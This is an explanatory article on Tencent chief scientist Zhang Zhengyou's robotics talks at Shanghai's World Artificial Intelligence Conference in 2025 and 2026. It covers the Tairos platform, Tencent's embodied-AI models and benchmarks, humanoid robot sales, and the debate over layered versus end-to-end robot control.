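# Zhang Zhengyou's speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

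## Zhang Zhengyou, his laboratory and the Shanghai conference

Zhang Zhengyou is the chief scientist of Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, and the director of its robotics laboratory, Robotics X. He spoke about robots at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025 and July 2026. In the first talk he introduced Tairos, a platform of software and cloud services for robot makers. In the second he argued that a machine that has to act in the physical world needs more than skill with language. No full transcript of either talk appears to be public, so his words come from Tencent's announcements, press reports and interviews he gave at the conference, often in translation.

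Zhang came to robotics from computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. He took his doctorate at the University of Paris-Sud in 1990 and later spent 20 years at Microsoft Research, where he did his best-known work. Measuring real distances in a photograph requires knowing the camera's internal geometry, such as its focal length and the exact centre of its image. In *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration*, Zhang (1998) recovered these values from a few photographs of a flat printed pattern, taken at two or more different angles. Each photograph yields two equations for the camera's five internal parameters, so three photographs are generally enough. Software then adjusts the estimates, including one for lens distortion, until the predicted positions of the pattern's corners match the observed ones as closely as possible. The pattern can be laser-printed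 and attached to something like a hard book cover, whereas earlier methods needed an expensive object with two or three planes at exact right angles.

The method won him the Helmholtz award in 2013, a prize for computer-vision papers that have proved their value over time. According to a biography from the Greater Bay Area Science Forum (2023), he has more than 250 papers and nearly 200 patents.

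That biography also lists him as director of two Tencent laboratories, Robotics X and the AI Lab, but the AI Lab post is out of date. Another Tencent executive, Jiang Jie, headed the AI Lab by the time the company disbanded it on 20 March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent revokes AI Lab* (2026). Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026) reported that Tencent moved some of the staff to the team that builds its Hunyuan language models. In its announcement from that year's WAIC, Tencent (2026) listed Zhang as chief scientist and director of both Robotics X and the Futian Lab.

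The Futian Laboratory, named after a district of Shenzhen, is formally the Guangdong Provincial Laboratory of Embodied Intelligence. Embodied intelligence is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. Tencent set up the laboratory with IDEA, a research institute for the digital economy, and it opened on 15 November 2024 with Zhang as director, according to 凤凰网's *前优必选联席CTO廖洪涛入职腾讯* (2026), an item on the news portal Phoenix. It researches robots for the places where people live. The item reports the hiring of Liao Hongtao, formerly joint chief technology officer of the robot maker UBTech, who took charge of embodied intelligence there in October 2026. At UBTech, Liao had led the development of a robot operating system, which fits a laboratory that focuses more on software than on robot bodies, unlike Robotics X when it started.

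### From building robots to supplying them

Tencent announced Robotics X in 2018 without naming its head. The same day, the Chinese portal NetEase reported that Zhang had resigned from Microsoft and would probably join. KrASIA, an English-language outlet on Asian technology, repeated the report. The laboratory is in Shenzhen, and Tencent's *Robotics* page describes its field as mechatronics, perception and control, which in practice meant building machines.

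The technology outlet 36Kr listed the laboratory's main robots in an article that appeared in English as KrASIA's *JD and Tencent want to power robots, not build them* (2025): a self-balancing bicycle in 2018, a quadruped with wheels on its legs in 2021, a robotic hand called TRX-Hand in 2023 and an elder-care robot in 2024. The first date must refer to the start of the work or to an early prototype, because Tencent did not show the bicycle in public until 20 November 2020, when it also showed Jamoca, a four-legged robot that could walk, trot and jump. According to *机器狗走梅花桩*, a report on the Global Times website 环球网, Jamoca was tested by climbing steps to a height of 60 centimetres and then crossing a row of posts like those used in kung fu training, with uneven gaps and height differences of up to 16 centimetres between neighbouring posts.

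The elder-care robot, Xiaowu ("The Five" in English), combines several of these lines of work. It has wheeled legs, multi-fingered hands and touch-sensitive skin over large areas of its body. Zhang described its main job as helping people move. His examples, given in a profile by the World Internet Conference (2025), an international organisation based in Beijing, were transferring an old person from bed to wheelchair, steadying someone who is walking and getting a wheelchair up a ramp. According to the same profile, Xiaowu moved slowly, had trouble with dialects and accents and could not read emotions accurately. It also cost hundreds of thousands of yuan, far too much for mass production.

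In an interview during WAIC 2025 for the business outlet Yicai, published as Zheng's *Humanoid Robot Sector Awaits Its ‘iPhone Moment,’ Tencent Executive Says*, Zhang explained why Tencent had built its own robot hardware. When the laboratory started, he said, it was nearly impossible to find a manufacturer that could produce the hardware for a humanoid, a robot with roughly human form, so "we had to develop both the software and hardware ourselves". That changed from the second half of 2023, as many robotics companies appeared and robot dogs, humanoids, touch sensors and dexterous hands came on the market. Zhang concluded that Tencent now had to work with the makers of such hardware, or its own technology would never leave the laboratory.

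Zhang's explanation holds for humanoids, which he was referring to, but less well for robots in general. The laboratory had already bought a four-legged machine years before 2023, since Jamoca, in 2020, ran Tencent's control software on a body from an outside supplier. The laboratory also kept building its own robots once there were suppliers, including Xiaowu in 2024. The shift looks more like a gradual change of emphasis than a reversal. Commercial reasons probably contributed too, since Robotics X had not put any product of its own on the market as of July 2025, according to Zheng.

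### The terms, and a mug

Zhang's talks and the reports on them use half a dozen technical terms, some of which overlap. To tell these terms apart, suppose a person asks a robot to take the dirty mug from the kitchen table and put it in the dishwasher.

This whole problem belongs to the field of embodied intelligence. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines the field broadly as AI integrated with physical systems, including drones and vehicles as well as robots. Chinese researchers often require more than a body. *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that the machine keeps learning from its interactions with its surroundings, whereas a conventional model learns from a fixed set of data. Under this stricter definition, a robot that drops the mug should grip the next one differently. Hannas and colleagues also report that many scientists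 and companies in the United States and Europe expect general AI, meaning AI as versatile as a person, to come from language models, while developing it through machines that act in the world has wide support in China.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and outputs text. Given a picture of the kitchen and the request, it can generate a description, such as "The mug is to the left of the kettle, and the dishwasher door is shut." It can also generate a plan to open the door, pick up the mug and place it on the upper rack, but it does not carry out the plan.

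A vision-language-action model (VLA) closes that gap. It takes the same picture and an instruction such as "pick up the mug", and outputs where the arm should go next and how far the fingers should close. As the arm moves, the model receives new pictures and produces new movements.

A world model predicts how a scene will change, such as whether the robot's elbow will hit the kettle if the arm swings in from the right. Researchers have no agreed definition of the term and apply it both to systems that generate video and to systems that predict only a few numbers, such as the mug's position after a push. World models can be used for planning. Towson, in *A Summary of Tencent’s Robot Brain Tairos (1 of 4)*, describes how a Tencent model called RxBrain handles a task like opening a door by producing, for each step, a written instruction and a predicted picture of how things should look afterward.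 For the mug, the first picture would show an open dishwasher. Before the robot moves, the system can compare predictions and reject a plan that would knock something over.

The remaining two terms describe how to put the parts together. In a layered architecture, a planner turns the request into steps, a perception model finds the mug and its handle, and a third model moves the arm. If the mug falls, engineers can check whether the planner chose a bad step, the perception model misjudged the handle or the hand closed too late, and they can replace the faulty part and keep the rest. The drawback is that information can be lost between layers. If the perception model passes on only the mug's position, the part that controls the grip receives no signal that the mug is wet.

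Developers train an end-to-end model as a single model that goes directly from camera images and other sensor readings to movement, without such connections between separate parts. Anything visible in the images, including the wet surface, can affect the grip. But the developers need a great many recordings of robots doing things, which are expensive to collect, and a failure is harder to trace to its cause.

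A VLA can control a robot alone or serve as the movement layer beneath a separate planner. People in the industry often use "VLA" to mean only an end-to-end design, as 36Kr's article on KrASIA does when it contrasts modular platforms with unified VLA models. Tencent's 2026 models are an example of the layered arrangement, with a reasoning model, a VLM for perception and a VLA each handling a different part of the robot's intelligence.

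### WAIC and its humanoids

WAIC is a trade fair, an academic meeting and a diplomatic occasion. The 2025 conference was the eighth, according to China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025), and its full title now includes a "High-level Meeting on Global AI Governance". The state helps organise the conference as well as attending it. China's science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai government hosted it in 2021, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), whose vice-chancellor spoke there.

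The main programme is a small part of the conference. The organisers' report for 2021, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021), lists opening and closing ceremonies, two plenary sessions, 11 themed forums and nearly 100 other forums. The most prominent guests appear at the ceremonies and plenaries. *Quotable quotes from WAIC 2021* (Shi, 2021) records that Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, spoke at that year's opening. In 2025 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took part in a public dialogue at the science plenary.

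At company forums, by contrast, the company picks the speakers and commonly uses the occasion to launch something. China Daily's *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng* (2025) reported that SenseTime presented its own robotics platform at a forum on the sidelines of the 2025 conference. Zhang gave his 2025 talk at Tencent's forum, and in 2026 he presented the company's robotics strategy amid another round of Tencent launches. Such talks are good evidence of what Tencent wants robot makers to believe about its products, but Zhang's interviews with reporters are often a better source for his own opinions because he had to answer questions.

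The conference around him was changing quickly, but published counts of its humanoid robots disagree. 36Kr wrote that WAIC had 18 humanoid robots in 2024 and more than 90 models in 2025. The number 18 also appears in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Fudan University unveils emotional humanoid caregiving robot at WAIC* (2024). SHINE's *Humanoid robots in the spotlight at technology conference* (2024) counted 25 in the exhibition's humanoid area. It also described one display, the "Eighteen Guardians", in which 18 humanoids from 15 companies moved under joint control, and the lower figure may well come from that display. For 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025) reported 208 humanoids from 36 companies. That is more than double 36Kr's figure, perhaps because 36Kr counted models and the city counted individual machines.

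By any of these counts, the number increased severalfold in a year. In August 2025, days after the conference, Shanghai published a plan to attract 100 leading embodied-intelligence companies by 2027 and to raise the industry's core output above 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion.

Science and Technology Daily's *Embodied AI, Homegrown Chips Take Center Stage at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes robots and computing power as the two main technology themes of that year's conference. Dancing robots still drew visitors, but exhibitors now wanted to show robots working. One zone had more than 300 robots, not all of them humanoid, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026). Some worked on a replica electric-vehicle production line. In a mock pharmacy, one AI model controlled three robots from three different manufacturers, which divided up random orders and fetched the medicines.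 The pharmacy exhibit was not Tencent's, but it demonstrated the arrangement Zhang had been recommending for a year, in which one company supplies the intelligence and others supply the robots' bodies.

### Before 2025

Zhang had led Robotics X for seven years by the time of the 2025 talk, but there is hardly any record of earlier appearances in Shanghai. Tencent Cloud Developer's *2019 World AI Conference* page lists him among the guests at Tencent's forum that year, on AI for social good, but does not include what he said.

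No dated source documents a WAIC talk by Zhang between 2020 and 2024. Press reports from those years quote other people from Tencent. Futu (2020) quoted the chief operating officer, Ren Yuxin, and reports in 2021 quoted Pony Ma. In *Robots steer toward tomorrow's world*, Wang (2022) quoted Wu Yunsheng, the head of a Tencent computer-vision laboratory, on a search for pulsars. Zhang may have spoken at a smaller session that no reporter covered.

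In November 2021 he gave a keynote elsewhere, at a Tencent event in Wuhan, which 苏 covered at length in *腾讯张正友:全真互联意味着连接一切、打通虚实*. He spoke about merging the virtual and physical worlds, and argued that virtual and augmented reality headsets still confined people to one or the other.

The record of his WAIC speeches therefore begins in July 2025, at Tencent's forum. 36Kr called the speech a "rare public appearance" and wrote that Tencent had persuaded him to give it.

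## The 2025 talk: software for other companies' robots

Zhang spoke on 27 July 2025, the second day of the conference, at a forum where Tencent presented its robot platform alongside several other products. These included a model that generates explorable 3D scenes, new tools for building AI agents, and more than ten agents for particular lines of business, according to 李 (2025), in *2025WAIC丨腾讯AI应用全景图亮相,混元3D世界模型首发即开源*, a report for the Global Times website. "Tencent wants to be a partner to robot manufacturers," Zhang told the forum, in KrASIA's translation. Tencent would supply the software robots use to perceive, plan and decide, and other companies would make the machines. He has also said that Tencent would rather be the platform and the brain than build hardware all over again, according to 凤凰网.

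The announcement also credits him with the grander idea that such a brain would turn robots from machines that passively carry out instructions into "intelligent life forms" that adapt to the real world. Nearly the same words appear in 中国日报网's *腾讯云姚一兆:用全栈AI助力具身智能赛道加速发展* (2025), an item marked as advertising, about a speech that Tencent Cloud vice-president Yao Yizhao gave that November. The phrase looks like company copy and is weak evidence of what Zhang himself expects.

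The strategy relied on robot makers needing outside help. 36Kr's reporters wrote that many start-ups lack the computing power to train large models, and that adapting a model to each new task with labelled examples is expensive and hard to scale. The online retailer JD.com, which had noticed a similar need, launched JoyInside around the time of the conference, a service that gives robots conversation and long-term memory. JD.com researcher He Xiaodong told 36Kr that many robot companies were good at movement and control but knew little about language models or speech. The reporters thought both companies might have chosen well, since robot makers would need models and computing power no matter which robot makers won.

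Tencent called Tairos the first platform in China to offer robot models, development tools and data services in modular form. The claim depends on that full description, because the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center had already launched Hui Si Kai Wu, a platform meant to run several kinds of robot, in March 2025. Beijing Municipal Government's *First in World! A 'Robot Brain' Capable of Autonomous Decision-Making* (2025) described it as the world's first general platform of this kind. China Daily reported that SenseTime's platform came out on the same day as Tairos.

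### What Tairos contained

The platform's Chinese name, 钛螺丝, means "titanium screw" and sounds roughly like "Tairos". At launch, the platform had two parts, a set of models called SLAP3 and a set of cloud services. The letters in SLAP3 probably stand for sensing, learning, action and planning, which Yao listed together in his November speech.

SLAP3 contained three kinds of model. Planning models break a task into steps, perception models interpret the surroundings and the robot's own state, and perception-action models convert sensor readings into movement.

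Suppose someone asks a robot to bring the umbrella from beside the front door. The planning model splits the request into steps: go to the door, find the umbrella, pick it up, come back, and hand it over. The perception model uses camera images and signals from the robot's joints to detect that the umbrella is leaning against the wall with its handle up and that the robot's right hand is empty. The perception-action model then moves the arm and closes the fingers. If the umbrella slides to the floor, the perception model detects the change and the planning model has to add a step. According to *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on teams of robots, modular systems commonly monitor the outcome of each action and revise the plan when the feedback contradicts it.

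The perception-action model takes in its own sensor data, so it depends less on the other layers' output. At least in its lowest layer, SLAP3 was therefore closer to an end-to-end design than the word "modular" suggests.

Customers could choose which of the three to use. Zhang said a company that was already good at perception could use only Tencent's planning or action models.

The cloud services covered simulation, training and data. In a simulator, a robot can drop a virtual umbrella thousands of times without breaking anything. Training services let a company adapt a model on Tencent's computers, and data services help it store and organise the recordings used for training. Developers accessed all this through a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code to build into their own programs, or an application programming interface (API), which lets a robot's software send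 requests to Tencent's models and receive answers.

Zheng reported in the same week that Tairos was already running in robots from Unitree, Leju Robotics, Yuejiang Technology and Zhongqing Robotics (EngineAI). It is unclear how much of the platform each company used. Tencent's web page for the product, *TAIROS Open Platform for Embodied Intelligence*, now describes two cases. One is a pilot in which a Unitree G1 guides visitors at the Mogao Grottoes exhibition centre in Dunhuang. In the other, an EngineAI robot assists shoppers in a Shenzhen store. Both jobs seem to depend more on talking to people than on handling objects.

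### Customers who can build their own

36Kr's reporters also noted that a platform of separate modules may not appeal to robot companies that prefer a single end-to-end VLA, a design that was already common in the industry. Zhang accepted this and said, apparently in answer to reporters, that companies able to build their own end-to-end model "are not our target customers".

His reply shows whom Tencent wants to sell to. He conceded that the companies strongest in AI may not need Tencent, which leaves the companies that cannot train end-to-end models. Their number will shrink if they learn how or if good end-to-end models become free to download. He did not claim that modules work better, although *WAIC观察｜从展台到产线，具身智能还差几步* (韦, 2026) reports that he defended layered control on technical grounds a year later.

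Taken literally, Zhang's concession means that most of the humanoid market by volume is outside Tencent's target, or soon will be. AgiBot and Unitree together accounted for about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). AgiBot is developing its own AI model for robots, GO-3. Unitree plans to spend part of the money from its share listing on AI models, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026).

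In practice the division is less sharp. Unitree was among the first users of Tairos, and 羊城晚报's *2026WAIC丨让具身智能听懂人，腾讯一次发布三大具身基座模型* (2026) lists Unitree and AgiBot among the companies that worked with Robotics X over the following year. A company can train its own models for movement and still want another company's software for a museum tour. Tencent also added its own VLA when it upgraded Tairos in 2026, so customers can now get that kind of model from the platform.

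Zhang also said that Tencent did not intend to profit from Tairos. "Our goal is to grow the robotics industry as fast as possible," he said. KrASIA's article links this to neutrality, which matters because the robot makers compete with one another and may hesitate to depend on a supplier with ambitions of its own. Asked about Tencent's investments in the field, Zhang said he did not handle deals himself but saw investing as a way to "grow the ecosystem".

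Even if the statement is true of Tairos, Tencent could still make good money from the services around it. Training and simulation require a lot of computing, and Yao said in the November speech that Tencent Cloud also offers robot companies clusters of AI chips, storage, a system for training models, and real-time audio and video. Towson, who discloses paid consulting work for Tencent, compares the plan to Android, which Google lets phone makers use for free while it earns money from the services that run on it. If Tencent follows that model, it can use Tairos to win cloud customers without making a profit on the platform itself.

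A later commentary, *从PPT到生产线，巨头们跨过具身智能“理想国”* (李, 2026), described a sharper change of course. 李 wrote that Robotics X was still following "three no's" in 2025 (no hardware, no mass production and no commercialisation), and contrasted this with the full range of robot software and services that Tencent presented a year later. The laboratory had never kept strictly to the no-hardware rule, since it had built an elder-care robot in 2024.

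### The "brick" phone

Zhang was more guarded when he spoke to Yicai during the conference. He told Zheng that the field had not had its iPhone, and had not even reached the "brick", the bulky early mobile phone. Many people used such phones in the 1990s even though they were very expensive, whereas most humanoids were still at the stage of data collection and research.

Early mobile phones were heavy and expensive, but many people bought them because they could make calls away from a desk. To reach the same "brick" stage, humanoid robots need buyers who want them for the work they do, even at a high price. The iPhone stage, when a product becomes good enough and easy enough for almost everyone, comes much later.

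Zhang nevertheless said he had "no doubt" that humanoids would enter every household "in my lifetime". He said they would spread first in particular industries, and then into homes as costs fell.

Du Guangda, an official at China's industry ministry, sounded more impatient at the same conference. He said that humanoids were moving into practical industrial use and about to enter mass production, according to Xinhua's *China advances toward scaled commercialization of humanoid robots* (2025). Both men could be right, because factories can produce robots in large numbers before most buyers have regular work for them.

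"In my lifetime" is also hard to prove wrong. Zhang finished his doctorate in 1990, so the forecast could have decades left to run. Other Chinese forecasters have given dates. In 新民周刊 (2025), a Shanghai news weekly, the digital-economy scholar Liu Xingliang expected elder-care robots to go through trials in care homes and wealthy neighbourhoods until 2027, at about 100,000 yuan or more each. He expected them to reach some households between 2028 and 2030, at about 50,000 yuan, and to become as common as home appliances by 2035, at 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. Ge (2026) reported in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expected a ChatGPT-style breakthrough for AI in the physical world in about five years.

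### Who bought the robots

Estimates of humanoid sales in 2025 differ by several thousand. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 worldwide, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Another research firm, IDC, counted about 18,000, according to 新民周刊 (2026). Unitree's prospectus ranks the company first, ahead of AgiBot, with more than 5,500 humanoids and 32.4% of the market, which implies a total of about 17,000.

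Humanoid production has grown quickly since then. Counterpoint Research estimated that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and projected over 50,000 for the full year. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reported that AgiBot's output had reached 15,000 by June. Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at AgiBot, called 2026 the first year of real deployment.

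Zhang's comparison, though, is about what buyers do with the robots. Research and education were among Unitree's main markets in 2025, while AgiBot and UBTech concentrated on commercial and industrial customers, according to China Daily (2026). Even in the first half of 2026, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. The data and research robots fit Zhang's description exactly. The entertainment robots fit it less well, because a company that rents out a dancing robot is paid for what the robot does, though this is far from the household help he had in mind.

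Service and guidance accounted for about 19% of shipments, manufacturing for 13%, and warehouses and logistics for 5%. Together, these uses made up roughly 8,000 robots in six months, bought for more or less ordinary work. Some of the robots are partly research machines, since Counterpoint Research describes shops and unstaffed pharmacies as important places for gathering training data. Given these figures, almost none of the shipments could have gone to private homes.

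Some customers already pay "brick" prices. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for 820 million yuan in 2025, or about 760,000 yuan ($109,000) each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Unitree's robots are far cheaper. The company shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 on total revenue of 1.15 billion yuan, so their average price was probably below 165,000 yuan, even before subtracting robot-dog revenue. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was, and a small but growing share of buyers have work for the robots to do, so the field is nearer to the "brick" than when Zhang spoke. Zhang remained cautious, telling Yicai and other outlets in July 2026 that embodied intelligence had still not been deployed on a truly large scale.

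Investors were less cautious. On 19 August 2026, Unitree became the first humanoid robot maker to list on a mainland Chinese stock exchange. It sold shares in Shanghai at 150.8 yuan, or 219 times earnings, when the industry average was about 39. The shares closed their first day up 460%, which valued the company at 341.8 billion yuan, about $51 billion, according to *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). At that price, buyers were paying more than 1,200 times earnings.

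The listing counts against the most pessimistic reading of the Yicai interview, that nobody will make money from humanoids for years, because Unitree is profitable and its revenue rose by almost half in the first six months of 2026. But a share price of 1,200 times earnings reflects investors' hopes for a much larger market later on. It is little evidence of whether today's customers find the robots useful, which is the issue in the phone comparison.

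### The coverage in 2025

The three main reports differ widely. In a 2025 article for the Global Times website, 李 followed the product announcement, gave Zhang one sentence in a long list of Tencent launches, and stated as fact that Tairos was the first platform of its kind in China. KrASIA's *Tencent ups its AI game with a flurry of releases* (2025), also adapted from 36Kr, said more cautiously that Tencent "marketed" it that way.

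36Kr's article on Tencent and JD.com treated the talk as business strategy. Its reporters compared the two companies, asked which robot makers would want separate modules, and got Zhang's remark about target customers. That remark is the most revealing one he is known to have made about Tairos that week.

Yicai led with Zhang's doubts about commercial returns and wrote in its headline that the sector was waiting for an "iPhone moment". Zhang was more pessimistic than the headline, telling the paper that the sector had not yet produced even the equivalent of the first clumsy phone.

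## The 2026 talk: why language is not enough

On 18 July 2026 Zhang spoke again at Tencent's forum in Shanghai, this time less about customers and more about what intelligence requires. According to Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), a Guangzhou daily, he said that today's smartest AI is still essentially a "brain in a vat". It reasons, writes and answers questions well but has no direct exchange with the physical world, so it may not really understand where objects are, how they relate in space or what can be done with them. It also struggles to adjust its actions to feedback as its surroundings change.

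He added that language is only a channel for expressing intelligence, not all of cognition. Real intelligence, he said, needs language, vision, a sense of space, control of a body and feedback from the surroundings to work together. In Tencent's English version, these abilities must be "tested in a continuous loop of perception, physical interaction and action".

The vat comes from a philosophical thought experiment. In the usual version, a computer feeds a brain in a tank the same signals it would receive from a body, and the puzzle is how the brain could tell the difference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always lived this way could not mean real trees by the word "tree", because it had never had any contact with one. Zhang's worry about understanding is close to Putnam's point. The comparison is otherwise loose, because the philosophers' brain gets constant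 feedback on what it does, though from a simulated world, while Zhang finds that AI lacks feedback.

The claim that language is not the whole of cognition is easy to accept, since animals without language navigate and handle objects. The claim that the best AI copes badly with space and feedback is bolder, and experiments can test it.

The argument is close to the mainstream in China. Hannas and colleagues collected statements from leading scientists there, including Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who called embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to keep developing. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argued that people learn and decide through contact with their surroundings as well as by thinking, and that embodied intelligence will lead to general AI. In March 2025 the premier mentioned embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time, and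 eight leading universities have announced plans for a degree in it.

These statements come from a selection of prominent people, not a poll. Supporting the embodied route also does not mean giving up on language models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, for example, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain. Hannas and colleagues caution that embodiment will not automatically produce general AI.

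### Three models and a brain

Tencent responded to the problem with three models, all built on its Hunyuan models. They therefore start from much the same kind of model as the "brain in a vat", with added training in space and movement. Their division of labour resembles that of SLAP3 a year earlier.

Tencent compared each model to a part of the brain. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 is the "right brain", which takes in images, space and scenes. Hy-Embodied-RxBrain-1.0 is the cerebrum, which plans and imagines what will happen. Hy-Embodied-VLA-0.5 connects the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, to the body. The labels are loose, and Wei (韦), reporting for the Beijing News, instead described RxBrain as a bridge between the brain's left and right halves.

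According to the technical report *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the perception model has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It uses only about 3 billion of them for each small piece of text or image, so a robot gets its answer sooner. Tencent trained the model to judge distances, point to the part of an object a robot can grip, trace the path of a moving hand and spot where a job has gone wrong. Tencent then trained it further on problems with checkable answers. Finally, Tencent had this model write out its reasoning on many more problems, kept about a million good examples and used them to train a fresh copy.

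The model averaged 65.6 points on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, against 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, a general model of similar size from Alibaba. It came first among models of comparable size on 19 of the tests. Tencent ran the rival models itself, and at least one of the tests is its own. But on Where2Place, which tests whether a model can point to a suitable free spot for an object, it scored 65, below all four models of comparable size, including Tencent's previous one.

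Most of these tests consist of questions about pictures or video, so they cover only the perception part of Zhang's loop. Navigation in simulated buildings covers more of it, because the model has to choose a move, look at the new view and choose again. On R2R-CE, a navigation test of following directions, the model did best among systems that use only ordinary camera images.

Tencent announced that its perception model performs comparably to its previous flagship with one-tenth of the computing resources. The technical report supports a narrower claim. The new model has about 3 billion active parameters, compared with the old flagship's 32 billion, and its results are close but not equal. On the 23 tests of understanding the surroundings, the new model averaged 68.6 and the old flagship 71.1. Active parameters are only a rough guide to computing use, which also depends on how long a model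 reasons before it answers. The model is free to download, so outsiders can run their own tests, and *AIRIS* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in first-person video, already includes it.

### Planning in pictures

RxBrain, the most unusual of the three, is a model with 6.2 billion parameters. *RxBrain* (2026), a technical report by a team under Yufei Huang and Yuchun Guo, lists Zhang as a corresponding author. In one test, the model had to plan, in words and pictures, how to grip a blue cloth by its right edge, pull it to the left and let go. After each step, RxBrain takes its own predicted picture as input, as if it were a camera image, and plans the next step from it. The pictures show details that a sentence tends to leave out, such as how far the cloth should move.

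Tencent built the training material from videos of robots and people handling objects, which totaled 50,177 hours after filtering. An AI model divided the videos into short steps, each with a description and pictures from before and after. A checking model discarded about a quarter of the steps.

Zhang told reporters that the model clearly outperformed planners that use only text or join separate parts together. The team's own benchmark supports this claim. RxBrain scored 0.68 out of 1 for planning, compared with 0.52 for a system built on Nvidia's Cosmos 3 and 0.43 for one that joined a small Qwen model to an image generator. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did most of the grading. RxBrain's written steps scored 0.78, but its pictures scored only 0.52. Errors also build up as plans get longer, with the score falling from 0.69 for two-step plans to 0.55 for eight-step ones.

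On the same benchmark's questions about robot tasks, however, RxBrain scored 72.7 overall, behind Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller general model, at 78.1. RxBrain was the best at judging whether a task had succeeded and at revising a plan over several rounds, but on recovering from errors it scored 72.7 against Qwen's 96.0. Zhang complained that ordinary AI adjusts poorly when things change, but here an ordinary model was much better than RxBrain at choosing what to do after a mistake.

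### From plans to movement

The action model came out before the talk, and its technical report, *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), dates from June. Like RxBrain, it builds on a small model from an earlier family, which Tencent described in *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026) in April. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters interprets the camera images and the instruction, and a much smaller network converts the result into movement as sets of 50 hand positions. The positions are relative to the hand's current position, so robots with different arms can use the same output. Separate software calculates how each robot's joints should bend. This design suits Tencent, which wants to supply many robot makers.

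The model learned from more than 10,000 hours of people doing 70 kinds of task with hand-held grippers, which matches the figure in Tencent's announcement. It can then learn from its own failures. An operator watches the robot, interrupts when it is about to make a mistake, takes it back to an earlier point and demonstrates the right movement. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the correction and less likely to repeat the error. This is learning in the loop Zhang described, although a person supplies the correction.

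Two further products, TairosAgent and Apexio, are meant to join the models into one system, so that the robot keeps perceiving, deciding and acting. TairosAgent is a framework for building agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Apexio is an agent that the Tencent product site calls "always-on". Zhang's argument depends heavily on this part, because three separate models do not form a continuous loop, but it is also the least documented. The launch material describes what the agents are for but gives no test results. Tencent also announced that it had tried the three models in retail guidance, visitor assistance and elder care, but it gave no figures for those trials.

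Tencent added the new models and agents to an upgraded Tairos, which it said would remain open. The platform now also includes software that adapts it to different makers' hardware. Zhang compared the robot industry to phones and computers, where some companies build everything themselves, as Apple does, and others supply a platform, like Android or Windows. He placed Tencent in the second group. Over the previous year, Tencent had worked with robot makers including Unitree, AgiBot, Yuejiang, Leju, Songyan Dynamics and Huayan. Other partners, including Bosch and the cultural sites of Dunhuang and Jingdezhen, offered places to use the robots.

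### Prediction and layers

Zhang was less certain about the technology when he spoke to Yicai and other outlets, telling them that methods had converged for language models but not for embodied intelligence. The industry talked about vision-language-action (VLA) models in 2025 and world models in 2026, but there was no agreed way to build a world model.

He told 韦 and other reporters that VLAs have a clear weakness because they cannot predict the consequences of an action, whereas a world model can. This is true of a plain VLA, which outputs its next movements without predicting how they will change the scene. But a VLA can be trained to predict future images as well as actions. *RxBrain* cites several systems that do this, so the two kinds of model are already merging.

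Zhang was more confident about layered control. He expected it to last "because this is close to the structure of the human brain", though the models inside each layer would keep changing. This is slightly at odds with his talk, where he described Tencent's direction as a move from separate modules to an integrated whole. RxBrain partly reconciles the two by keeping the layers but having the planner pass down pictures as well as words, so less information is lost.

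The comparison with the brain is a weak reason, since a machine can work well without being built like a brain. The brain does have specialised parts, and the spinal cord handles some reflexes without input from the brain. But the brain's parts are densely connected and develop together, which also fairly describes a large end-to-end model trained all at once.

Zhang also gave a better reason, which is speed. He said a VLA takes about 100 milliseconds to decide, which is too slow if a robot trips against a person and has to react at once. Tencent's own VLA runs more slowly than the robot's motor control loop, so the robot carries out one batch of movements while the model computes the next. Other laboratories have also found layers useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks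 when they supervise a controller trained beforehand.

The case for end-to-end models is that engineers often guess wrong about which parts a task needs. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges recalled expecting that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The American company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations, so a separate layer for force would have been unnecessary.

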